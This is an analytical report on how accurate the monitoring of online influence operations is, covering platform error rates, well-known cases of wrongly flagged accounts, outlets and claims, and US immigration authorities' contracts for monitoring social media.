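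A fuller case for attribution would follow something like the framework in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026), from NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga. The framework combines technical evidence, such as a network's web infrastructure, with behavioural evidence, such as patterns of cross-posting, and the political context. Analysts using it also state how confident they are. Attributions by Viginum and the platforms can still be contested, as some cases in the next section show.

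Account totals are also a poor measure of influence. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) simulated how messages would spread through 19 repost networks from the Twitter archive. Each account that received a message had one chance to pass it to each account that had reposted its posts in the past. They compared messages starting from an operation's accounts with messages starting from the same number of accounts chosen at random or from the densest part of the network. Some operations reached as many accounts as the well-connected accounts did, or more, while others reached far fewer. The simulation measures how well placed the accounts were to spread messages, and cannot show whether anybody believed them.

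### The error rates that platforms publish

Meta released its first worldwide precision figures in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 90 per cent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct. Meta removed less than 1 per cent of everything posted on the two services that quarter, and removed less than 0.1 per cent of it by mistake.

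Wrongful removals can fairly be reported as a share of all removals or as a share of all posts, but the two figures sound very different. Up to one in eight removals on Instagram was wrong. If just under 0.1 per cent of all posts were wrongly removed, that would mean almost 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts, and people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter.

These figures cover all of Meta's content rules, from nudity to fraud, so they are very weak evidence of accuracy on misinformation or influence operations. If 1 per cent of all removals concerned influence operations, half of those were mistakes, and precision on everything else were 90 per cent, the overall figure would fall only to 89.6 per cent. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish transparency reports twice a year, but Meta's precision figures are global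 and can't serve as an error rate for disinformation in Europe.

Meta also decides what counts as a mistake, which can affect the figures it reports. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. The company attributes the apparent increase to new training that changed how reviewers labelled the samples. The same report discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" late in 2025, but does not give the number of people affected.

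Reversals on appeal are an even poorer measure of accuracy, because many people never appeal and the platform that made the original decision usually also judges the appeal. A low reversal rate could mean that the software is accurate or that users have given up appealing.

The published evidence of errors in removing networks of fake accounts is indirect. In late 2025 Meta changed its rules to help genuine communities, pages and groups stay online when an influence operation had targeted them or taken them over. The change suggests that Meta's removals had sometimes affected people other than the operators.

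Evidence about the accuracy of state units is just as thin. Viginum's totals count cases, not wrongly suspected accounts. One small set of figures covers the Global Engagement Center, the part of the US State Department that countered foreign propaganda. During the 2020 election it sent 15 relevant tips to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that DiResta helped to run. The researchers thought nine worth passing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what the group sent them. A tip that researchers drop isn't necessarily wrong, and DiResta is defending her own work, but the figures suggest that outside review filtered out a good part of the state unit's tips.

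### Why nobody can count the misses

Platforms can in principle check precision in the field by having people examine a sample of flagged accounts. This doesn't work for recall, because covert operators try to hide how many accounts there are to find.

For some kinds of content, platforms can avoid this problem. Meta estimates how much nudity remains on its services by having reviewers label a sample, which works because a reviewer can recognise nudity by looking. Reviewers can't reliably recognise a competent fake account this way, because it looks like a real person's. Such accounts can also be rare. In one set of conversations described earlier, on the 2020 presidential debates, operation accounts made up only 0.05 per cent of the accounts, so even reviewers who made no mistakes would find only about five in a random sample of 10,000.

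Monitors could estimate how many accounts they have missed with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if a platform finds 100 accounts, an outside team finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200, and the platform has found half. This works only if the two searches are independent. Teams that look for the same signs or share tips will find more of the same accounts. With 60 on both lists, the estimate drops to 133 even if there are really 200, and the platform appears to have found 75 per cent.

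Comparing platforms shows that some accounts escape detection. According to DiResta, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that accounts Meta had already identified were still active on X, including 81 linked to China. On 31 October 2026, two weeks after X announced its 13,000 suspensions, ABC News reported in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) that analysts at the company Graphika had found Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign, active on X again. These findings give a minimum number of misses, but not the total needed to calculate recall.

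Automation may make some misses harder to notice. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was adding more advanced AI to its enforcement and would also use AI to measure how much prohibited content remains. Different language models often make the same mistakes, so the measurement software could miss the same content as the enforcement software. Human reviewers checking a random sample would reduce that risk.

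### What outsiders can still see

For several years, outside researchers could check some of the platforms' work using data from removed accounts, such as Twitter's archive. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter released posts from six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta reports that the six networks had produced 705,864 tweets, 84 per cent of which received no likes. X left out this kind of detail in August 2026.

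The arrangement broke down within months. Members of Congress and writers given access to Twitter's internal files argued that contacts among platforms, researchers and officials amounted to organised censorship. By early 2024, X had largely stopped sharing information about influence networks with other companies, according to a *Washington Post* report that DiResta cites. X made its announcement almost three months after OpenAI's report on the data-centre campaign.

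Some researchers have managed with less data. Warren told Jackson and Hendrix that many commercial tools will count posts containing certain words even when they won't supply the text of millions of posts. Counts were enough for most of the Zelenskyy study, but they can't be used to find coordinated accounts. *Darren Linvill*, Clemson University's page about its researcher, says that the university's Social Media Listening Center gives him data that other institutions lack. That helps to explain why so much of the recent independent evidence comes from Clemson. Its Media Forensics Hub published reports in 2026 on an Iranian operation, a returning Chinese network called Green Cicada and Storm-1516's stories about the Hungarian election. Other teams may struggle to repeat that work, though Warren and colleagues have published their data and code for the Zelenskyy study.

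The US government has also closed or reduced the units that did this work. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the cuts, reports in *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) that over a year the administration cut agency staff and dismantled centres that tracked foreign influence. The Global Engagement Center has lost its funding. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, has also closed, under what DiResta describes as political pressure.

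The administration mainly argues that "countering disinformation" had become a pretext for censoring Americans. In 2026, Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, released internal documents that she said showed the Global Engagement Center taking part in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta replies that none of the centre's 15 tips asked anyone to remove anything and that the platforms made their own decisions. DiResta's account is strong evidence against the claim that the centre ordered removals through the partnership. It does not fully answer the concern about government pressure, because a platform may find it hard to ignore a tip it knows came from a government.

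Rogers nevertheless praised X's August announcement as a move towards exposing propaganda instead of suppressing it. Five days after she released the documents, a State Department contractor advertised for researchers to map bot networks and investigate foreign influence campaigns.

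## People, outlets and claims that were wrongly flagged

Platforms and governments publish few error rates, so most public evidence about wrongly flagged people comes from individual cases that came to light through leaked documents, lawsuits or complaints. In several of these cases, analysts had found something real, but they or their readers drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Americans on a list of Russian-linked accounts

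From August 2017 to December 2018, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, ran a public dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed the hashtags, topics and links most popular among more than 600 Twitter accounts. The Alliance described the accounts as linked, "wittingly or unwittingly", to Russian influence activities, but kept their names secret.

Analysts built the list from networks of accounts that engaged with content from Russian media and influence operations. An algorithm picked the most influential accounts in those networks, and the team did not check every one individually. An American who often shared articles from the Russian broadcaster RT could be listed despite having no connection to the Russian government.

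Journalists and politicians often treated the dashboard as a tracker of Russian bots. Twitter's staff identified the accounts on the list and reviewed them. The Twitter Files, a series based on the company's internal documents, quotes their conclusion that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". The Washington Times (2023) reports that Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, complained in an email that the dashboard wrongly branded genuine conservative users as Russian bots.

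Some of the harm fell on people whose causes the press linked to Russia. The Twitter Files mention Devin Nunes, a former chair of the House Intelligence Committee, and supporters of the hashtag #FireMcMaster. Rod Bishop, a British rugby player, called his inclusion on the list "nonsense" because he supported Ukraine. Roth thought real people had been labelled "without evidence or recourse", so he wanted to warn the Alliance that Twitter would publish the list if the Alliance did not. Some colleagues were wary of confronting a politically connected organisation.

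The Alliance replies that it never called all the accounts bots. It had explained at the time that some were automated, some were trolls and some were real users, and that many were not in Russia. It also corrected reporters who misread the data, for example by attributing a conservative hashtag campaign supporting the television host Laura Ingraham to Russia. It says the top hashtags and phrases on most days concerned Ukraine, Russia and Syria rather than American politics.

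The Alliance's best evidence concerns #releasethememo, an early 2018 hashtag calling for the release of a Republican memo about the FBI's Russia investigation. Data that Twitter released almost a year later included more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts the company itself had linked to foreign operations. There was therefore some foreign involvement, but the Alliance had also estimated that Russian-linked accounts made up "a very, very small percentage" of all engagement with the hashtag. That estimate does not support the claim that Russia was behind it.

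This defence supports the Alliance's honesty better than it supports the dashboard's design. Under the phrase "wittingly or unwittingly", sincere people who shared the wrong articles also qualified for the list, so it was almost impossible to be on it by mistake. The dashboard also had no control accounts. Suppose 30 of 600 listed accounts (5 per cent) used a hashtag on a day when 5 per cent of all Americans tweeting about politics used it too. The hashtag might appear near the top of the dashboard even though the listed accounts were using it at the same rate as everybody else.

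The Alliance argues that nobody could have used a secret list to silence or defame the people on it. Secrecy protected them from being named, but it also prevented them from objecting and outsiders from checking the selection. Matt Taibbi, who published the Twitter documents, complains in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68* that the Alliance did not answer his questions beforehand, and suggests that the project was a media fraud. The documents support the criticism that the project measured poorly, but its published methodology disclosed that real users were included, which is hard to reconcile with fraud.

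The Alliance retired the dashboard partly because of conversations with Twitter. Its successor, Hamilton 2.0, avoids the problem by following only official and state-backed accounts, whose operators identify themselves.

### Three Dutch articles in a European database

EUvsDisinfo, a website run by the European Union's diplomatic service, has a public database of what its staff consider pro-Kremlin disinformation. People choose the entries, so a wrong entry is a human error, but software that matched posts against the database would repeat it.

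The site could list an article even if it was not false. European Interest, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the site also listed coverage "in line with identified pro-Kremlin disinformation messaging". By 2018, the database had more than 3,500 entries in at least 18 languages, and it relied on a network made up largely of non-governmental groups.

Three of the entries were articles from Dutch outlets: the regional newspaper *De Gelderlander*, the blog GeenStijl and the opinion site The Post Online. *Dutch Parliament Approves Motion Calling To Disband EUvsDisinfo* (Schenk, 2018) reports that the articles had quoted pro-Kremlin people and organisations or criticised Ukraine. *De Gelderlander* had written about the Buk missile that brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014 (DutchNews, *Dutch media outlets take EU to court over disinformation claims*, 2018). It is hard for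 a newspaper to cover a dispute over who is responsible for an attack without sometimes quoting the side that denies it. The fictional reporter in Lille, who only quoted a candidate on sanctions, could be flagged in the same way.

The publishers went to court to demand a correction, with a hearing set for 14 March 2018. EUvsDisinfo had already removed two of the articles after complaints. On 8 March it removed the third and announced that all three had been "wrongly included". Lead Stories' *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure* (2018) reproduces the statement. EUvsDisinfo also promised to improve its internal procedures.

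EUvsDisinfo cannot take articles offline, so the harm was to the outlets' reputations. A public body had accused them of spreading a hostile government's propaganda. The project's reputation also suffered. The Dutch parliament passed a motion calling for EUvsDisinfo to be abolished, arguing that government bodies should not label publications fake news. DutchNews (2018) reports that the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, had supported EUvsDisinfo but backed down after the vote.

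The Dutch government told parliament, in an answer published in the official record, Officiële Bekendmakingen, that only ten volunteers were still active for the website. With so few people covering so many languages, some entries may well have received little checking. It took publishers with lawyers to obtain the correction, but it came within weeks, which is fast compared with Hamilton 68, where the people affected had no entry to dispute.

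### Political labels for thousands of French users

In July 2018 the French press reported incidents involving Alexandre Benalla, one of President Macron's security officials. EU DisinfoLab, a non-governmental organisation in Brussels, noticed unusually high social media activity about the affair, according to Foitzick's *GDPR fine for NGO using tweets for a study*. In August it published a study of this "hyperactivism" on Twitter and tried to identify the possible political origin of the tweets.

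The researchers processed data from 55,000 accounts and classified more than 3,300 of them by their users' politics. They published the raw data without replacing the users' names with codes or taking other basic precautions, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines. The files also contained information about some users' religious beliefs. Anyone who downloaded the files could look up how the researchers had classified a named user.

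Users complained to the data protection authorities in France and Belgium. The Belgian authority fined EU DisinfoLab €2,700 and the researcher €1,200. It found that publishing political profiles of identifiable people could expose them to discrimination or discredit.

The listed breaches of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cover most stages of the work:

- processing personal data without a valid legal basis
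- breaking the special rules for sensitive data, such as political opinions
- failing to inform the people concerned
- failing to keep the data secure

EU DisinfoLab was also fined for failing to keep records of its data processing and to assess the risks in advance. The entry for the researcher does not list these breaches. Foitzick, a lawyer, concludes more broadly that a tweet remains personal data even if its author posted it publicly.

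The fines do not show that the political labels were wrong. Publication could harm a user whom the researchers had correctly placed on the far left or far right as much as, or more than, one they had misclassified. Measures such as precision do not capture this harm, because a correct label counts as a success.

The ruling, *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (Autorité de Protection des Données, 2022), also records that the study grew out of an article by Nicolas Vanderbiest, who managed a company that sold social media audits, and that two directors of EU DisinfoLab held shares in that company.

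Publishing raw data lets other people check a study, which the secrecy of Hamilton 68 prevented. Replacing names with codes makes people harder to identify, but anyone can paste the text of a public tweet into a search engine and find who wrote it. Researchers can limit this risk by sharing the full data only with reviewers who agree to protect it and publishing totals for everyone else.

### A coronavirus claim that Facebook stopped removing

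Facebook more clearly misjudged what was false. In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, the company added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of false claims it removed. On 26 May it dropped the rule, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin and advice from public health experts. President Biden announced the same day that he had asked the American intelligence agencies for a new report on the virus's origin.

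The claim remained unproven after the reversal. When the agencies reported that August, most judged, with low confidence, that the virus had probably not been genetically engineered, and two thought there was too little evidence to decide. Facebook had treated a claim that lacked good evidence as if it had been disproved. The rule also risked catching people who claimed instead that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory, since moderators and software could easily confuse the two claims.

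For three and a half months, users whose posts Facebook removed lost the chance to argue about an open question. Facebook did not say in its announcement how many posts it had removed under the rule or whether it would restore them.

A detector's measured accuracy can fall sharply when such a rule changes. Software that flagged only posts calling the virus man-made would have had a precision of 100 per cent on 25 May and zero two days later, even if the software and the posts stayed the same. Facebook could have reduced the harm by adding a note about the state of the evidence to such posts instead of removing them.

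### Who paid for a Romanian TikTok campaign

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent with little support in earlier polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Declassified intelligence documents described a surge of coordinated TikTok activity in his favour, including paid posts by influencers. One document compared the influencer campaign to an earlier Russian operation in Ukraine. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the vote.

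Two weeks later, the Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, whose candidate had run against Georgescu. The influencers had described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and comments under their videos promoted Georgescu. The party acknowledged paying for a campaign but denied that it had meant to help him.

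If that account is right, investigators had correctly identified a paid campaign, but its resemblance to a Russian operation was weak evidence of who had paid for it. The finding that the party paid covers only part of the activity and does not rule out Russian involvement in the rest. In September 2025 Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu and alleged that Russia had conducted a wider influence campaign around the election.

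The consequences were much greater than in the other cases because millions of people had to vote again. The mistake about who sponsored the hidden campaign does not fully explain the new vote. Such a campaign can break electoral law whoever pays for it, and the court also objected to how Georgescu's campaign had been financed.

### China and the American data centres

OpenAI's evidence of a Chinese campaign against American data centres is strong, though limited, and includes more than the topic of the posts. The people who asked ChatGPT for cartoons about electricity prices also asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, and for messages in which they would pose as Chinese immigrants in the United States. Americans worried about their electricity bills would have little reason to make either request.

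The campaign may not have influenced anyone. Linvill, the Clemson researcher who had found no engagement with the posts, called the affair a "non-story", according to Stan (2026) in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*.

Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, reports that opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 percentage points between a University of Pennsylvania survey in February and March and another in August. The timing also makes ninety unseen posts from January an implausible explanation for that rise. An undiscovered campaign might have contributed, but nobody has shown that one did.

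Walker's headline suggests a large Chinese role, and many readers probably read no further, but the article describes the domestic opposition as "very real". In a YouGov poll, about 60 per cent of Democrats, 48 per cent of independents and 33 per cent of Republicans said new data centres were bad for the country.

In spring 2026, hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against the approval of a 40,000-acre data centre project. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the project's lead investor, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. Richards (2026) reports in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that O'Leary later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit. In *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Brumfiel (2026) found other wealthy technology figures making similar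 claims with little direct evidence.

Members of Congress have meanwhile asked several agencies to act:

| Month in 2026 | Who asked | Request |
|---|---|---|
| June | House Energy and Commerce Committee | The FBI and White House advisers should brief members on foreign propaganda against data centres |
| September | Representatives Jason Smith and John Moolenaar | The tax authority should investigate tax-exempt groups with alleged Chinese links |
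| December | Representative Pat Fallon | The Justice Department should investigate Chinese links to a campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland |

*China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports the September request, and *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports the December one. These requests for investigations are not evidence that the allegations are true, but local campaigners could face a tax or criminal inquiry as a result.

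There is some evidence for a financial link. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party has funded small American activist groups that now campaign against data centres. In one or two places, these groups and many angry residents helped block a project. But Masley thinks ordinary local opposition is far greater than all the foreign activity. This view carries some weight because Masley has little sympathy for the protesters and stresses the benefits of economic growth.

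A group can take money from someone with foreign sympathies and still consist of real Americans who believe what they say, so its funding is a separate question from whether its accounts are fake. Authorities can reasonably ask whether the group should disclose the money, but software that compares posting times cannot determine that.

### A vendor's report on real posts

Much of the press coverage in July relied on Alethea, a company in Washington that sells what it calls "threat intelligence and narrative risk". It studied foreign posts about data centres from the first half of 2026. Its examples included pro-Kremlin accounts that complained about electricity prices, Chinese state media that republished satellite images of data centres near homes, and fake pages apparently run from Bangladesh. *The New York Times* based an article on the analysis, with a headline about China, Russia and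 others seeking to inflame the debate.

In an opinion article, Richards found nothing factually wrong with Alethea's examples and considered the Bangladeshi pages a real concern, but objected to grouping them with ordinary journalism. One example was a pro-Russian account's repost of thermal images that the American public broadcaster PBS had aired as news. The images were unchanged and counted as foreign influence only because of who reposted them. In another, Chinese outlets had repeated reporting by Reuters and *The New York Times* on household bills, often for readers outside the United States.

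Alethea did not dispute that description and told Richards that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they don't need to. This is reasonable, since a monitor that ignored accurate posts could have missed the operators OpenAI caught.

The company also said that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", and that to suggest otherwise "would be dishonest". It had not claimed that fake accounts caused the backlash, but a reader could easily take parts of its report as a claim about impact. The report warned that the activity, if left unchecked, could lead to "stalled permits, radicalized opposition" and abandoned projects, and it called data centres the first industry in which the foreign "playbook" had "fully played out".

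Alethea has a commercial interest in companies worrying about hostile narratives. That doesn't prove its choice of examples was biased, but it is a good reason to ask what share of all views of posts about data centres went to the foreign posts. The report doesn't give that figure, and without it a client cannot tell whether to spend money on countering foreign accounts or on talking to local residents.

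### Which question got the wrong answer

In most of the cases here, someone took the answer to one question as the answer to another, whereas Botometer's errors were mainly in the score itself.

| Case | What the evidence supported | What people took it to show | Question at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton 68 | The accounts engaged with content that Russia also promoted | Russia ran the accounts | Who is behind them? |
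| Dutch articles | They contained quotes or opinions that matched pro-Kremlin messages | The articles were disinformation | Is the claim false? |
| Origin of COVID-19 | Nobody had good evidence that the virus was man-made | The claim was false | Is the claim false? |
| Romania | Somebody paid influencers in a concealed campaign | A foreign state had paid them | Who is behind them? |
| Data centres | Small foreign campaigns existed | They drove the public opposition | Did it have any effect? |

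The last question is not one of the four that monitoring systems are usually meant to answer. The Belgian case does not fit the table, because the regulator objected to how the researchers used their answers, whether or not the answers were right.

Better software would have prevented few of these mistakes. Even a perfect detector of pro-Kremlin narratives would have flagged a newspaper that quoted the Kremlin's supporters. It would have helped more if the monitors had stated what they were checking for and had notified those they flagged, who could then have objected.

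Cases like these show how errors happen, but not how often. EUvsDisinfo withdrew three of the more than 3,500 entries then in its database, or fewer than one in a thousand. Its error rate could be higher, because those three were the entries whose publishers complained. Other outlets may not have noticed that they were listed, or may have had no money for a lawyer. A collection of famous mistakes can also make monitoring look worse than it is, because journalists rarely write about a correct flag on an obscure account.

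To estimate the error rate, independent reviewers would have to check a random sample of entries. If they checked 300 and found no errors, the true rate would very probably be below 1 per cent. They could have done this for EUvsDisinfo, whose entries were public. For Hamilton 68 they would have needed the secret list, and for Facebook's coronavirus rule, the removed posts, which only the company had.

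## How the same tools are used to watch critics, protesters and migrants

Governments seldom publish the lists that their monitoring produces, but they usually leave records when they buy the service. Requests for bids and contract awards show what officials wanted and what they paid for, but not what the staff went on to do. Evidence of that has to come from court papers, leaks and interviews, and is much scarcer.

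### ICE and its "negative references"

On 1 December 2026, the *Christian Science Monitor* and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published an investigation of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants. The reporters drew on two government documents, a May 2025 work statement for contractors and an August 2025 privacy assessment.

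ICE wanted a contractor to monitor "all social media activities" in real time on Facebook, X, Instagram, Flickr, Snapchat, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Reddit and Pinterest. According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), the contractor was to summarise each day's negative references to the agency and sort posts about it by whether they were favourable, hostile or neither. It was also to follow how a user's mood, subjects and rate of posting changed over periods ranging from days to months. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that contractors may use facial recognition, search for deleted posts and write psychological profiles.

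ICE's stated purpose is to protect its staff, buildings and operations. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the privacy assessment, which gives the aim as identifying "potential threats and dangerous activities" that could disrupt ICE's lawful work. The danger is real. In September 2025 a gunman fired on ICE's Dallas field office and killed two detainees. ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), says that death threats against officers have risen by 8,000 per cent since Donald Trump returned to office. That is 81 times as many, but DHS declined to give the number of threats when asked, so the rise could be from one to 81 or from 100 to 8,100.

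A longer version of the request, from November 2024, lists the statistics ICE wanted in each report. The first is the "total number of negative references to ICE found in social media", followed by separate totals for threats against senior leaders, employees and facilities. The officials who wrote the list distinguished criticism from threats and wanted both counted.

ICE's request is so broad because of its criteria for looking more closely at a person. Signs that someone might carry out a threat include "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". The contractor must also search for anything that might disrupt ICE operations in a given place, which could include a lawful protest or a neighbour's warning that agents are in the street. Once the contractor has identified a threat, it has 24 hours to compile the person's legal name, date of birth, Social Security number,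 addresses, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history, as far as records allow. If it can't find a full name, ICE will accept a photograph and a list of possible relatives.

ICE may have asked for some capabilities that never existed. It wanted to know which websites people had visited before making a threat, but in the same document it barred the contractor from entering restricted sources or bypassing access controls. It is hard to see how anyone could trace a stranger's browsing under those rules. The required platforms also include StumbleUpon, which closed in 2018, so officials evidently reused old text. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) describes the request as nearly identical to one from 2020.

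The monitoring began before Trump's second term. The 2020 request led to a $5.5 million contract with Barbaricum, a defence and intelligence contractor in Washington, which ran through Joe Biden's presidency. The Independent notes that the deadline for answering the 2024 request fell two weeks before Trump returned to office. In June 2025 ICE issued another notice, *Threat Mitigation and Monitoring* (2025), which gave small businesses a week to describe what they could do.

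Contract records on HigherGov, a procurement database, show that ICE extended the old contract to 20 September 2025. Two days later it hired Amivero, a small Virginia company, from 16 bidders. The order is worth up to $8,186,089 over three years. ICE has so far committed $3.4 million of that, and an average of 15 people work on it full time.

### What happened to people who were noticed

The best evidence of how ICE uses the service comes from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of August 2026, based on federal documents, contractors and former agents. A passage from the investigation on The Currency describes daily reports and dossiers that give a poster's name, location, date of birth, workplace and Social Security number. So contractors supply much of what ICE asked for. Hannah Critchfield, one of the reporters, told PBS that the monitoring had also flagged activist groups that alert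 residents to ICE activity.

The Office of Professional Responsibility, which runs the contract, is ICE's internal affairs office and usually investigates misconduct by ICE employees. According to Talking Points Memo's *ICE's Round-the-Clock Digital Dragnet*, which quotes the *Journal* at length, a court declaration states that the office conducted at least 131 investigations of threats and doxxing (publishing people's private details to expose them) between January 2025 and March 2026, or about two a week.

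Two a week is a very low base rate. Suppose that a million posts a week mention ICE, and that the software catches both real cases but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. The 15 staff would get about 1,000 false alarms a week, or nearly 70 each, and precision would be 0.2 per cent. They would then have to tell the two real cases from posts that were merely angry, and the result would depend on how carefully they read.

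In January 2026, David Streever of Rochester, New York, emailed ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, after federal immigration officials shot and killed two American observers in Minneapolis. He compared Lyons to a Nazi and predicted that Lyons's conscience would torment him. According to *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* (Joffe-Block, 2026), two agents travelled more than 330 miles to Streever's home on 23 June and left a warning notice with his wife. She told them he was in Europe, so agents tracked his return flight and went to the airport to confront him. They missed him there and tried the hotel he had listed with the border authorities. They closed the case a week after the first visit. The government defends such visits as a way to prevent violence, but its court filing did not argue that the email was a threat it could prosecute.

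Talking Points Memo treats this case as apparently a product of the new surveillance programme. The court record suggests otherwise, because someone at ICE had forwarded the email to the office over its "potential threatening undertones". Streever's case is therefore poor evidence of what the social media monitoring picks up, but much better evidence of what the office can do with a name, including using travel records to find a man who had written one rude email.

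On the same day, agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator who was working at a polling place in Syracuse. They asked her to delete an Instagram post that identified the agent who had shot Renee Good, one of the two observers, but she refused. DHS later alleged that she had posted the agent's home address, which she denies. The dispute matters because publishing a home address puts a family at risk in a way that naming an officer in the news does not. She has filed a public records request for the evidence and has reportedly not been charged. Her congressman, Mannion, complained to DHS that the warning letter contained errors and that no agent had signed it.

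DHS has also tried to identify anonymous critics. *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism* (2026) reports that DHS sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas, demands for information that don't need a judge's approval. A list by the digital rights group EFF includes a demand concerning six Southern California accounts that documented immigration activity, which DHS withdrew after a court challenge. In another case, Google gave ICE the data of an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest.

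The *Journal* found ten people who had fought attempts to unmask them. Judges upheld four of the demands, all from grand juries. DHS dropped three others, and three were pending. None of the ten people had been charged. People who fight a subpoena are an unrepresentative sample of those targeted, because someone who has made a real death threat has less reason to go to court. Other investigations of online threats have ended in convictions.

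Lawyers told the *Journal* that the subpoenas began to surge in September 2025, when Amivero's contract started. The contract may not be the cause, because immigration raids and protests against them were also growing.

DHS denies that it conducts mass surveillance or tries to suppress speech, and says the subpoenas came from investigations of threats and doxxing. Lauren Regan, a lawyer for several people whom agents investigated, told the *Journal* that her cases involved rudeness and nothing close to a true threat. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’*, thinks ICE uses threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it dislikes. The public record isn't enough to determine how common each kind of case is, but an outside reviewer could estimate this from a random sample of the dossiers.

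In January 2026 an ICE agent told a woman who was filming him that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the video has had more than seven million views and that DHS has repeatedly denied that such a database exists. The agent's taunt is weak evidence for the widely repeated claim that it does. But the denial does not rule out files on named people, which a contractor can compile without anyone calling them a database of terrorists.

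### Zignal Labs and the route to policing

Zignal Labs, a San Francisco company, became known for counting how often stories were mentioned online. In January 2021 the *Washington Post* used its counts, which did not require identifying any users, to report that mentions of election fraud had fallen from 2.5 million to 688,000 in the week after Twitter suspended Trump.

By 2025 Zignal's customers included the Israeli military and the Pentagon. The reseller Carahsoft supplies Zignal licences to ICE under a five-year, $5.7 million contract that became public that September, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025).

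Software that counts posts repeating a narrative needs little alteration to watch critics, protesters and migrants, because it has already collected and sorted the posts. A communications department looks at the total, while a police analyst can also read the posts behind it, see who wrote them, or narrow the search to posts from the streets around a demonstration. ICE's investigators had wanted these functions in one place for years. In papers that EPIC obtained through an access request, ICE (2023) specified a "geo-enabled, text analytics, social media, and web-monitoring platform" that could work in near real time.

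ICE has not publicly explained how it uses Zignal. The licence would look the same in procurement records whether the agency was following foreign propaganda about its raids, looking for threats or searching for people to deport.

In 2015, during the unrest over Freddie Gray's death after his arrest, ZeroFox, a security company that looks for leaks and threats online, offered its services to Baltimore officials for free. It sent the police a list of "threat actors" that classed peaceful organisers of Black Lives Matter protests as physical threats. The Intercept's *ICE Is Paying a Controversial AI Firm* (2026) reports the founders' explanation that the classification probably reflected the organisers' follower counts, and that "physical" meant only that they were acting in real life.

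DHS signed a $15 million contract with ZeroFox in July 2026. ICE told its employees that the company would help keep their identities private. Some employees fear that managers will use ZeroFox to find whistleblowers, but nobody has shown that managers have done so.

Authorities also use monitoring to measure opinion about immigration raids. Jezebel's *Big Brother Is Watching Your Online Criticism of ICE Crackdowns* describes briefings from a Louisiana data-sharing centre on public sentiment towards the raids in New Orleans. The briefings included, for example, Reddit users' accusations that agents were racially profiling people. Such a briefing could inform officials without naming anyone. The same centre also tracked the tools protesters used to foil enforcement.

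A separate draft proposal, ICE's *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025), comes from the division that finds migrants for deportation. Contractors would start with a person and search social media and commercial databases for that person's addresses, vehicles and associates, to "aid in targeting individuals for arrest", in wording quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. ScheerPost (2025) describes plans for permanently staffed watch floors and warns that social media posts can now appear alongside location and biometric data in software from Palantir, a data-analysis company.

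| Service for ICE | Sought | Bought | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and sentiment monitoring | Requests in 2020, 2024 and 2025 | Barbaricum, $5.5 million; Amivero, up to $8.2 million | Daily reports and dossiers |
| Zignal Labs | Similar platform in earlier ICE papers | Licences, $5.7 million | Not public |
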